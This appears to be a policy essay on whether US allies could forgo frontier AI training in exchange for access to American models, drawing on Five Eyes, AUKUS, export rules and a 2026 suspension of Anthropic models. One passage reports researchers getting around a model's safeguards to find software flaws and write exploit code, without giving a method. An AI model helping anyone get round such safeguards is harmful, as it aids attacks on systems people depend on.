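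Joint development gives the ally the best insurance against losing access. Britain was able to test a bomb six years after the McMahon Act partly because men like Penney had learned the work at Los Alamos. If Japanese or British engineers helped to train a frontier model at an American company, their governments would have people who could resume the work at home. The guarantor may dislike this, since it would be training people for a programme that the ally had promised not to start. Britain and the United States also share design information with each other under the 1958 agreement, and an ally without frontier developers would have less to contribute.

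Britain's history gives allies a reason to build first and negotiate later. Canada did not build nuclear weapons and received no designs, while Britain received them after testing a hydrogen bomb. To reverse that incentive for AI, a guarantor would have to give its current and future model weights to states that train nothing near the frontier and withhold them from allies that do. The United States did the opposite with nuclear weapons, as its 1958 law required.

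## Sharing within small groups of allies: Five Eyes and AUKUS Pillar II

The United States shares warhead designs only with Britain, but it shares other military secrets with slightly larger groups. Through Five Eyes, it pools signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in 2021. Its Pillar I aims to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II is a joint effort to develop other advanced military technology, including AI.

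A guarantor that offered frontier AI to several allies at once would have to decide who gets what, who may pass it on, and what happens when an ally breaks with the group. Five Eyes has had workable rules for this for decades. AUKUS Pillar II is newer and has gone less well, but companies own much of the technology it covers, as they do with frontier AI.

### The tiers of Five Eyes

American and British codebreakers worked together in the Second World War. According to the *UKUSA Agreement Release* from the US National Security Agency (NSA), their governments signed an agreement, now called UKUSA, on 5 March 1946 to continue this work, and it expanded to include Canada in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The NSA now runs signals intelligence for the United States, and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does so for Britain.

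The fullest public version of the rules is a draft revision from the mid-1950s in the papers of LSIB (1955), the board that oversaw British signals intelligence. Under it, each side gives the other whatever it produces from foreign communications, including intercepted messages and translations, and can leave something out only if the other agrees. The rule for methods is looser, since either side can withhold a technique when its special interests require, as long as it tells the other and describes what it is holding back. An appendix requires both to supply raw intercepts and finished reports continuously, without being asked. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) cites NSA papers showing that the same principles still applied in the 1980s and 1990s. Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that sharing data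 and technology is still the default.

The NSA calls Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand "second parties" and all its other partners "third parties". The 1950s drafts of the UKUSA agreement also distinguished the two founders, the United States and Britain, from the other three members. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had not signed the agreement, but the founders would not treat them as third parties if they followed the same security rules. The three received only technical material relevant to their own tasks, and the head of the NSA or GCHQ decided what was relevant. Neither founder could work with a third party on intercepted communications without the other's agreement, or even reveal that UKUSA existed.

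The NSA has had bilateral third-party relationships with about 33 countries, including Germany, Israel, Norway, Sweden and Turkey. Third parties spy on one another, which second parties are not supposed to do. Some third parties also belong to a looser group called SIGINT Seniors Europe. According to The Intercept (2018), nine agencies formed it in 1982 to watch the Soviet military, and after the attacks of September 2001 it grew to 14 members and turned to counter-terrorism. Another group, Nine Eyes, left Germany out, and British minutes from 2009 describe the Germans as "a little grumpy" about it, according to The Daily Dot.

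Originator control keeps these tiers apart. Whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. In April 1955 the American board, USCIB, circulated a draft *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), under which neither founder could pass the other's intelligence to a collaborating Commonwealth country without consent. A 1961 agreement between the United States and Britain applied the same rule to all classified information. Under its terms, quoted in Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018), the recipient must protect the information about as well as its owner does, use it only for the stated purpose, and respect any patents or trade secrets in it. A British-owned firm in the United States can receive American secrets directly if it holds a security clearance that both governments recognise, but the rules normally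 exclude firms controlled by a third country.

The agencies also place staff inside one another. These "integrees" work under the host's orders, while liaison officers represent their own agency. By 1985 GCHQ had direct access to NSA computer systems. In 1993 NSA officials reviewing the exchange found that listing everything the two agencies shared would take too much work, and proposed listing what they did not share instead. Kim and Perlin describe an undated memo in which an NSA liaison officer complained that some integrees had begun to lobby for GCHQ. He also recorded that the NSA had refused to put a British integree in one post because the job would have revealed operations it did not share.

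### What members give in return

In 2013 NSA staff wrote briefing papers, later leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, on what each partner supplied and received. Canada gave the NSA access to places that Americans could not reach, and had opened covert sites at the agency's request. Australia helped to staff Pine Gap, a satellite ground station in central Australia, and took sole responsibility for reporting on several targets, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. New Zealand covered the South Pacific islands, among other targets. In return, all three got technology and intelligence from a worldwide network that none could have built alone. Britain did even more for the Americans. A 1997 NSA briefing paper for President Clinton noted that one part of GCHQ, which is redacted in the released copy, existed solely to carry out tasks for the NSA.

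Third parties trade on narrower terms. In NSA's *What Are We After with Our Third Party Relationships* (2009), an official explains that they mostly want American technology and global reach, and offer geography, languages and regional knowledge. The exchange can be lopsided. The United States and the second parties received about 400,000 location fixes a year from one direction-finding site in Turkey, while Turkey received about 5,000 from the same system. But Turkey also got equipment and intelligence on Kurdish militants, which it probably valued more.

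The official added that the NSA might share advanced techniques with a proven partner "in return for that partner's willingness to do something politically risky". This is an inducement, since the reward depends on what the partner does. But a bargain over frontier AI would reward partners for holding back rather than for acting.

UKUSA did not require its members to give up any capability. The 1950s drafts describe giving one side sole responsibility for a major task as "undesirable and impracticable as a main principle", and call only for the agencies to compare plans to avoid duplicating work. An appendix on wartime cooperation left each side free to build its own organisation and take on any task that served its national interests. Australia leads on Indonesia, but Washington could end that division of labour by assigning its own analysts.

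### When a partner falls out of line

In 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government under David Lange, which had promised to keep out nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. Early in 1985 it turned away an American destroyer, the USS Buchanan, because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cancelled joint exercises and gave New Zealand less intelligence. In August 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, the treaty that links both countries with Australia. New Zealand wrote the ban into law the next year.

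The intelligence cut was partial. New Zealand lost many American reports, but its signals agency stayed in the network and opened a new satellite interception station at Waihopai in 1989. Australia and Britain kept sharing their own material, though originator control prevented them from simply passing on what the Americans withheld. Kim and Perlin recount that Lange later said he first learned his country was part of an integrated international network from a book by the journalist Nicky Hager. According to leaked American diplomatic cables, full sharing resumed in 2009. An American warship visited in 2016, the first in over thirty years, and the ban is still law.

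The United States withdrew its promise to defend New Zealand, which was a burden to keep, but preserved most of the intelligence exchange, which benefited both countries. The NSA official interviewed in 2009 said that politics rarely disrupts these relationships, partly because each side fills gaps in the other's intelligence and partly because few officials outside the partner's defence and intelligence agencies know about them.

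Ukraine belongs to none of the Five Eyes tiers, but it relied heavily on American intelligence to choose targets and to warn of missile attacks. After Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the White House on 28 February 2025, the United States paused arms deliveries and then intelligence sharing. It also suspended Ukraine's use of commercial satellite images that the American government had paid for. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the pause to hitting a mule with a plank to get its attention. British newspapers reported that Washington had also told Britain not to pass American intelligence to Ukraine, a restriction that originator control would allow. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States lifted both pauses the same day.

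Because the arms pause coincided with the loss of intelligence, it is hard to tell how much the loss of intelligence mattered by itself. Agreeing to a ceasefire also committed Ukraine to fairly little, since Russia had to agree too. Still, the contrast with New Zealand is large. Ukraine was fighting a war and could not replace what it had lost, while New Zealand faced no nearby enemy and had something to trade. Gerzhoy's account of nuclear restraint, in which threats work on allies that depend heavily on the guarantor, would predict both results.

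An ally that gave up frontier AI and only used a partner's models would be closer to Ukraine's position than to New Zealand's, unless it supplied something the partner needed.

### What AUKUS Pillar II covers

Pillar II covers AI, autonomy, cyber, undersea systems, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare, among other fields, according to UK Defence Journal. Intelligence agencies own most of what they exchange under UKUSA, but firms own much of the technology in Pillar II, and export laws restrict its transfer even between close allies.

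Some of the first joint work under AUKUS Pillar II was on AI. In April 2023, at Upavon in southern England, the three countries flew a mixed group of drones that used AI to find and track military vehicles. The British government reported that the teams had retrained their models during flight and moved models from one country's aircraft to another's. Later that year, in South Australia, the three countries tested whether robotic vehicles could complete their missions under electronic attack. In December 2023 the defence ministers announced that all three would use common AI software on their P-8A patrol aircraft to analyse data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines.

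The trials showed that the three armed forces can exchange and retrain each other's models at short notice. Moving a model to another country's aircraft means handing over its weights, so these governments have already shared weights. But these were small vehicle-recognition models that any of the three countries could have trained alone. The official announcements did not include accuracy figures showing whether the combined group did better than each country's drones would have done separately. The trials are weak evidence of how the United States would treat a model that cost billions and that its allies could not reproduce.

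The main legal obstacle was the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under which American companies need a licence for most exports of military technology. Congress ordered a change in December 2023, and on 1 September 2024 an exemption took effect that lets approved firms and agencies in the three countries trade without individual licences. Australia's government estimated that the exemption would cover more than 70% of ITAR-controlled American defence exports to Australia. Some technologies are excluded and stay under the old rules, including naval nuclear propulsion, some stealth features and many missile components. These exclusions probably cover much of the work on hypersonic missiles, which is one of Pillar II's fields. The exemption does not cover commercial AI models, which fall under separate export rules.

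In mid-2025 the Pentagon opened a review of AUKUS, led by Elbridge Colby. Britain and Australia had to assure Washington of their commitment, and Trump confirmed his support in October, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Австралія Британія та Штати спільно розроблятимуть нові підводні безпілотники* (2026). Witnesses told the House of Commons Defence Committee (2025) that the partnership's success depended on presenting it as Trump's project rather than Biden's. Britain held its own review, but ministers decided to keep the report secret to protect what American and Australian contributors had said, according to the Cabinet Office's *AUKUS* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to judge Pillar II mostly from parliamentary inquiries and the three governments' announcements.

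### Delivery against promise

*AUKUS* (April 2026), from the British Defence Committee's inquiry, finds that the reasons for the partnership are still sound but that Pillar II has stalled. It also criticises fading political leadership and barriers to moving skilled workers between the countries. London Loves Business quotes its conclusion that Pillar II has "so far failed to deliver on its promise". Committee members returned from a visit to Washington convinced that time was running out.

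Part of the trouble is that Pillar II has no clear goal. Pillar I can be judged by whether it produces submarines, but the 2025 witnesses could not point to an agreed measure of success for Pillar II. They also said that ITAR, visas and security clearances were still barriers a year after the ITAR exemption. At another hearing, government witnesses defended Pillar II as a long-term effort on emerging technology. Members replied that after nearly four years companies still did not know what the three governments wanted to buy, and that ministers could not name anything in large-scale use.

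A month after the report, the defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", a set of sensors, weapons and other equipment for underwater drones. They expect the first items in service in 2027, according to the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. Each country will first develop its own equipment to fit all three navies' drones, with joint development and production to follow, according to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*. This order postpones the hardest question, whose factories will get the work. The partners' spending also shows that the new submarine takes priority over Pillar II. Winners of Pillar II's 2025 innovation challenge shared about £3 million, while Britain alone has committed about $8 billion to the submarine.

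The project may still turn out well. The Australian Department of Defence presents it as evidence of Pillar II's "maturity and momentum", and the ministers promised to widen licence-free trade, according to The National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026). Think tanks are more cautious. Edel's *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026) describes a framework that has yet to prove itself. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from ASPI, an Australian institute that the defence department helps to fund, credits Pillar II with useful mechanisms for cooperation but calls for results.

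Britain and the United States have meanwhile gone ahead on AI by themselves. In September 2026 they announced a partnership between the Pentagon's AI office and a new British AI taskforce, partly to protect critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Pillar II already covered AI, so the two governments presumably expected to move faster without Australia.

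### What each arrangement could offer

UKUSA suggests that a guarantor could share a frontier model's output without sharing the model. If the NSA used a model to find flaws in an enemy's networks, it could give its partners the list. Partner agencies would get much of the security benefit but no commercial benefit, because the rules restrict how they may use the information.

Membership in Five Eyes has not guaranteed access to frontier models. In June 2026 the five agencies jointly warned that AI would transform hacking within months. According to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, the warning came shortly after the US directive against foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, models that American intelligence agencies had received early. No exception for the other four countries was publicly known. Washington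 began relaxing the restriction with more than 100 American organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

Pillar II comes closer to what an ally would want in exchange for giving up frontier AI, because it aims to give the partners a share in making technology as well as using it. It could in principle make up for an ally's lost profits, skills and orders. But even three of the world's closest allies took nearly five years to agree on a first project, and that project is for equipment that earns little outside the armed forces. Frontier AI earns its makers billions, so American developers would have much more to lose by sharing production.

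### A tiered scheme for frontier models

A guarantor could combine the UKUSA rules with a requirement, which UKUSA never had, that members train no AI models near the frontier. The table lists what such a group might share.

| Benefit | Who would receive it | What the ally would owe in addition to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Every member | Test results, shared with the developer and the other members |
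| Cyber models without the usual safeguards | Members' cyber-defence agencies | Vetted staff, records of use, and reports of the flaws they find |
| Model weights | Members with sufficiently secure data centres | No onward transfer, including of adapted versions |
| A say in releases and cut-offs | Members that could have trained a frontier model | Acceptance of decisions that go against them |

Letting an ally test new models would be the guarantor's smallest concession. Government experts would examine each model before its release for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker build a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased American models since 2024, but Britain did not have to promise not to train frontier models in return. To make this access an inducement, Washington would have to withdraw it if Britain trained a frontier model, and would then lose some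 of the best testers outside the United States.

Commercial models refuse many hacking requests, which also hinders people defending their own networks. An unrestricted version would be valuable to a national cyber agency but dangerous in the wrong hands, so the guarantor would want the vetting and integrated staff that UKUSA members accept. If an ally reported the flaws it found, the guarantor would have a reason to keep sharing during a quarrel, as it did with New Zealand.

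Originator control would be harder to apply to model weights than to intelligence reports, which suit it because they go to a limited number of readers and soon lose their value. An ally can adapt a model with its own data, and the result contains work by both countries. The group would need a rule on who counts as the originator, or every adapted version could lead to a dispute.

The nuclear precedent suggests giving a say in decisions to the states that renounce the most, even if they are not the closest allies. West Germany got its place in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group because it had no nuclear weapons, and the United States did not have to share a weapon design to give it the seat. A seat in an AI group could come with a promise that no government would cut off a member without, for example, six months' notice. UKUSA has no such guarantee, because either founder can end it completely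 at any time by giving notice. This would matter far more to a country that had stopped training models than it does to an agency that can still intercept and decode for itself.

### Who is outside the circle

The states whose restraint would matter most are mostly outside both groups. Among the Five Eyes countries other than the United States, only Britain and perhaps Canada could plausibly train a frontier model in the near future. Japan, South Korea, Germany and France are third parties at best, and Nine Eyes, which includes France, did not admit Germany. The guarantor would have to give these countries its most sensitive technology, even though it spies on them and they may spy on it.

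Admitting new members would take time. Five Eyes has not added one since 1956. The AUKUS governments said in 2024 that they were considering Pillar II projects with Japan and consulting South Korea, Canada and New Zealand, but the British committee recommended pausing any expansion until the original three have produced results. Japan became easier to admit in 2025, when a law took effect that created its first clearance system for people in companies who handle sensitive economic information. South Korea and Japan would also have to trust each other. In 2019, during a trade dispute, Seoul announced that it would end their intelligence-sharing pact, and kept it only after American pressure.

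A larger group also gives each member less. If the guarantor admitted every country that might build a frontier model, it would be sharing with about a dozen governments, and a leak of the weights would become more likely. Snowden was a single contractor at the best-protected agency in the Five Eyes, and he exposed secrets of all five members.

### Models belong to companies

A government can share an intercepted message because its own agency collected it, but it cannot simply share a model that Anthropic or OpenAI owns. The UKUSA drafts dealt with a small version of this problem by requiring an agency that received a device from the other to pay any royalties, even if the first agency used it free of charge. The 1961 security agreement also protects patents and trade secrets. Rules like these could cover a licence for model weights, but the company could still set the price or refuse, unless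 Congress gave the government power to compel it.

Commercial use raises a harder problem. Under the UKUSA drafts, neither side could, without the other's consent, give intelligence to anyone who would exploit it for profit. That rule kept American and British firms from using the exchange to compete with each other. A comparable rule for AI would keep the ally's hospitals and banks from using the shared model, and the ally would lose most of the economic gains from using AI that might make up for not building it. Without the rule, the guarantor's companies would be supplying their own foreign competitors.

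Secrecy helped Five Eyes too. Lange could approve his country's defence policy without understanding the country's place in the network, and the NSA counted on few politicians abroad knowing about such ties. A country usually needs legislation and public debate to make private developers forgo frontier AI. Members of its parliament would ask what the country gets in return, and originator control might prevent ministers from telling them. Privacy International notes that governments already use the rule to keep shared intelligence from their own oversight bodies.

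Companies also choose partners by different criteria from governments. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos and in the meantime had a cyber model from OpenAI. An ally that did not get what it wanted from one American developer could try another, and a group run by Washington would have to prevent this to make access depend on restraint. Developers in allied countries are also making their own plans. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

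## Whether allies can rely on a promise of access

An ally that gives up frontier AI in return for access lets its engineers leave and its training programme lapse before it learns whether the guarantor will keep supplying good models on the agreed terms. By then it cannot easily go back to building its own, so it has little to bargain with if the terms get worse. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The guarantor may be sincere when it makes the promise, but both sides can see that the guarantor will have less reason to keep the promise later.

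The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Protection was worth 8 to the ally, after allowing for doubt, and access was worth 7 while it lasted. Trying to build frontier AI without the guarantor was worth 15s + 1, where s is the chance of success. If these are yearly values and the ally starts with a 70% chance, trying is worth 11.5 and accepting is worth 15, so it accepts. After some years without training a frontier model, its chance might be 20%, and trying would be worth only 4. The guarantor could then end access and the ally would still stay, because protection alone is worth 8.

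An ally that expects this has to guess how long access will last. Over ten years, trying to build frontier AI would have been worth 115 and protection alone 80, so access worth 7 a year has to last at least five years to make up the difference. A guarantor could also hold back its newest model for a year, or ask for a trade concession before renewing the agreement, without cutting off access entirely. An ally with no programme of its own would probably give in.

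### Garrisons and servers

Military guarantees have the same weakness, and guarantors have reduced it by placing troops and weapons in the ally's country that are hard to remove. American soldiers in West Germany would have been among the first casualties of a Soviet attack, so a president could hardly have stayed out of the war. Withdrawing a garrison takes months or years, and everyone can see it. Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw ground troops from South Korea met resistance in Congress and among his own officials for two years before he suspended it. American nuclear weapons on allied soil work in a similar way, since allies and enemies would both notice their removal.

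A guarantor can end an ally's access to a model on a developer's servers with a single letter, without putting any American in danger or moving any equipment. It loses some revenue and faces complaints, which may restrain it, but it does not have to abandon its own soldiers.

### The Diffusion Rule

The United States first sorted its allies by access to AI in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the Diffusion Rule. It introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025).

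The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen countries were exempt from most of the restrictions on chips, while China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy none. About 120 countries in between faced caps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). The top group did not match America's alliances. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) reproduces the list, which includes Ireland, a country in no military alliance. It leaves out Poland, whose chip purchases were going to be capped even though the United States had promised to defend it as a NATO member and keeps thousands of troops there.

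The same supplement has a second list, which is empty, for countries that had given the American government assurances and would receive a higher cap in return. Offering a larger quota in exchange for a promise is an inducement in the full sense, but the promises the government wanted were about export controls and the security of the technology, not a halt to training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant the rule to provide a three-year roadmap and some predictability for industry, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Four months after the rule was issued, the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind it, two days before companies had to comply. The administration also told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. One reason it gave, in BIS's *Department of Commerce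 Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), was that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The list of eighteen was still in the regulations in late July. More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as unenforced.

Most allies benefited from this, and Poland no longer faced a cap. But the favoured eighteen lost their advantage over everyone else, because one agency had written the rule and the next administration could drop it with a press release. An ally that had closed a training programme for a place in the top group would have been left with no advantage in return.

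### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. In the days before the release, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

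On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Europeans lost access within days of being offered it.

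The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also produced code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could produce the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check.

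The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated an AI model as controlled technology, and that in three advisory opinions since 2009 it had told companies that remote use of software on a server was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State Department and the Pentagon therefore had no formal opportunity to raise its effect on allies.

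Britain spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Another unnamed official called an exemption even for a G7 ally "completely illogical" in a newspaper story that Awesome Capital reposted as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). Both remarks were anonymous, but Britain did not get an exemption.

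At the G7 summit in Évian that week, government representatives discussed access for "trusted partners" with Lutnick over dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Lutnick's next letter, on 26 June, used the same phrase for more than 100 companies and government agencies, all American. Their foreign employees could also use Mythos 5, so a French engineer at an American bank could use it before the French government could. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls.

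| Date in 2026 | American action | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign nationals | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Exemption for listed organisations | Nobody | Over 100 American organisations |
| 30 June to 1 July | Controls withdrawn on both models | The public, worldwide | American organisations, with foreign partners waiting |

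After 30 June, Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for approval to use Mythos 5, although the law no longer required it. Lutnick withdrew the whole June order and wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence, in a post quoted by Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations approved on 26 June, and was still "coordinating" with the government about its foreign partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a return to the position before the order, which is true of Fable but not of Mythos.

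Anthropic promised the American government early access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers and a large allocation of computing power, but allies received no comparable promise. Axios notes that the Commerce Department can also withdraw access again.

### Reasons and reactions

The security case for restricting such models is serious. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The administration feared misuse by military intelligence services in China and Russia, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). If a hostile service can get around the safeguards, it can do so from a British account as easily as from a Canadian one, so exempting allies one at a time would have left the danger in place. Holding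 a model back also gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get it.

But the order let Americans use the models, and a spy can steal an American account too, so nationality was a poor guide to the risk. Chatham House adds that shutting out allied governments and their safety institutes does not prepare the United States for a crisis such as a financial crash caused by AI, and leaves everyone with less evidence about the models.

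Allied governments mostly drew conclusions about their own dependence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the country's AI capability the central question for its defence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure. Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates told Axios that strategic partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed.

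In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that Washington used export controls because they were the quickest tool available to address a domestic cybersecurity worry. It was not trying to hurt its allies and did not seriously consider them. That makes the episode worse as a precedent, because an ally can lose access for reasons unrelated to its own behavior.

The controls ended quickly partly because Americans had also lost access. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter opposing the controls. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality on 12 June, American customers would have kept their access and Lutnick would have faced much less pressure. Developers that now build such checks will make it easier to cut off allies without cutting off Americans.

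Users outside the United States could also switch to Anthropic's older models, OpenAI's models or Kimi, a Chinese model. An ally that had promised to use only the guarantor's models could not have switched to Kimi, and if American models were years ahead of all the others, there would be no good substitute.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the June release. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, a newer version, saying that only certain American organisations could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

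The reason became clearer later that month. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An American official said that the companies were American and that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that a British official confirmed the request. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations proposing that the institute take a leading role in global AI safety. His government played the matter down and stressed its close work with Washington.

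According to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House had not ordered anything, so Britain and the companies had no legal document to challenge. Anthropic appears to have complied anyway, and it had good reason to, because it depends on the government for contracts and had lost its best products for eighteen days in June.

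On 11 October the White House was reported to have reversed its position, so that developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. Butcher (2026), *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the story from The Telegraph and adds that Britain was preparing to press for tougher security and international rules. Like the earlier request, the reversal was informal. It let developers share models without giving the institute a right to them, so access is still voluntary, as it was before September, and another request could end it.

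The delay was short and the institute kept some access, so the practical harm was probably small. But pre-release testing is about the least demanding form of access an ally could ask for. The British testers' work benefits American companies, and the United States trusts their country with its warhead designs. If the United States will interrupt even this access for Britain, a larger promise to Japan or Germany would need some protection against reversal.

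### Weights held in escrow

One way to protect an ally is escrow, in which a neutral party holds something and hands it over if the agreement fails. The guarantor could deposit the encrypted weights of each new model with a country such as Switzerland, and the ally would receive the key if the service stopped for more than three days. The trigger should be the outage rather than a breach of the agreement, because the two governments could argue for months over whether a security emergency counted as a breach. With a three-day trigger, allies would have had Fable 5 on 15 June.

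The ally would need chips and engineers on standby to run the model. It could avoid a hurried transfer by keeping the weights in its own data centres from the start, as Britain keeps Trident missiles on its submarines, but thieves could then target them there at any time, not only after a cut-off.

The main drawback for the guarantor is that it can no longer enforce the safeguards. Fable 5 relies heavily on separate systems that block dangerous requests, and whoever holds the weights can run the model without them. Handing over the weights of Fable 5 would therefore come close to handing over Mythos 5. Washington would be most reluctant to deposit the models that allies most want. It could insist on chips that run the model only with remote permission, but it could then cut off an ally's access by withholding that permission.

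Escrow would only partly protect an ally if the United States gained a large lead. The United States could not recall weights the ally already held, but it could stop depositing new ones, and its fear of theft would grow with its lead. The ally's model would then fall further and further behind. It would still help hospitals and banks keep working after a sudden cut-off, but it would do little to protect the ally against slow exclusion.

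### Treaties and laws

The executive branch issued the Diffusion Rule, the June order and the September request on its own. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon, because a president would have to leave it openly and other allies would notice. But agreements on trade and technology usually let a government suspend its duties for national security, which was the reason the executive branch gave in June. A useful treaty would have to narrow the exception, for instance by listing the dangers that justify a cut-off and ending any suspension after 30 days unless the ally agrees to extend it.

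Such a rule would slow the response to a dangerous model. If attackers can already get around a model's safeguards, giving thirty governments a week's notice leaves the attackers another week to use it. A rule of equal treatment would avoid this delay. Washington could suspend a dangerous model at once, but only for everyone, including Americans. It would have to give up the right to reserve models for its own defenders first, which it wanted in September. American customers would lose access along with the allies, so their complaints would help the allies too, as happened by accident in June.

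American courts might protect allies better than a treaty would. The 2024 amendment to the US–UK nuclear agreement leaves disputes to consultation between the two governments, whereas a federal law on access could let customers sue. One customer with staff in Canada sued over the June order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Companies can also make binding commitments, and RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend service there. A court case can take months, though, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

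A treaty or law promising access would not be very secure if the American lead became large. Congress can repeal a law, and a president can leave a treaty. Keeping American models at home mostly sends customers to competitors when rival models are close behind, but with a lead of several years it could give American firms and armed forces an advantage that nobody else could buy, and the temptation to do it would be much stronger.

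### Penalties fixed in advance

The guarantor could instead agree in advance on what it will pay the ally if it ends access. It would still be free to end access in a real emergency. To collect the payment, the ally would only have to prove that the service stopped, not that the guarantor acted in bad faith.

A fair penalty for breaking a promise of access would cover the ally's cost of starting again. Leicht, who warns that his numbers may be well off, guesses that a coalition of medium-sized powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build its own frontier AI, including $275–300 billion for computing. Split among a dozen allies, that would be roughly $42 billion each. An American administration could not promise such sums without Congress. A guarantor that broke its promise might also refuse to pay the penalty, so it would have to hand over the money beforehand, perhaps to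 a fund held by a third country.

Smaller penalties might still deter careless cut-offs. A penalty of $100 million a day would have cost the Treasury $1.8 billion over the June suspension, and the prospect of paying it would probably have led someone to ask about allies before sending the letter. But smaller penalties would not deter a guarantor with a large lead, which would gain far more from keeping its models to itself than any penalty it would have agreed to would cost.

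The least burdensome penalty is to release the ally automatically from its promise to forgo frontier AI when access ends. The guarantor gives up nothing at first and loses the ally's restraint if it reneges. Any agreement should include this provision, but it is little help to an ally whose engineers left years ago.

### Keeping a way back

An ally can protect itself by giving up capability in stages. In the first year it might pause its largest training runs but keep its staff, its chips and its smaller models, and receive early access for testing in return. If that went well, it might shrink the programme and receive model weights. Each government risks only one step at a time, and either can stop if the other does not deliver.

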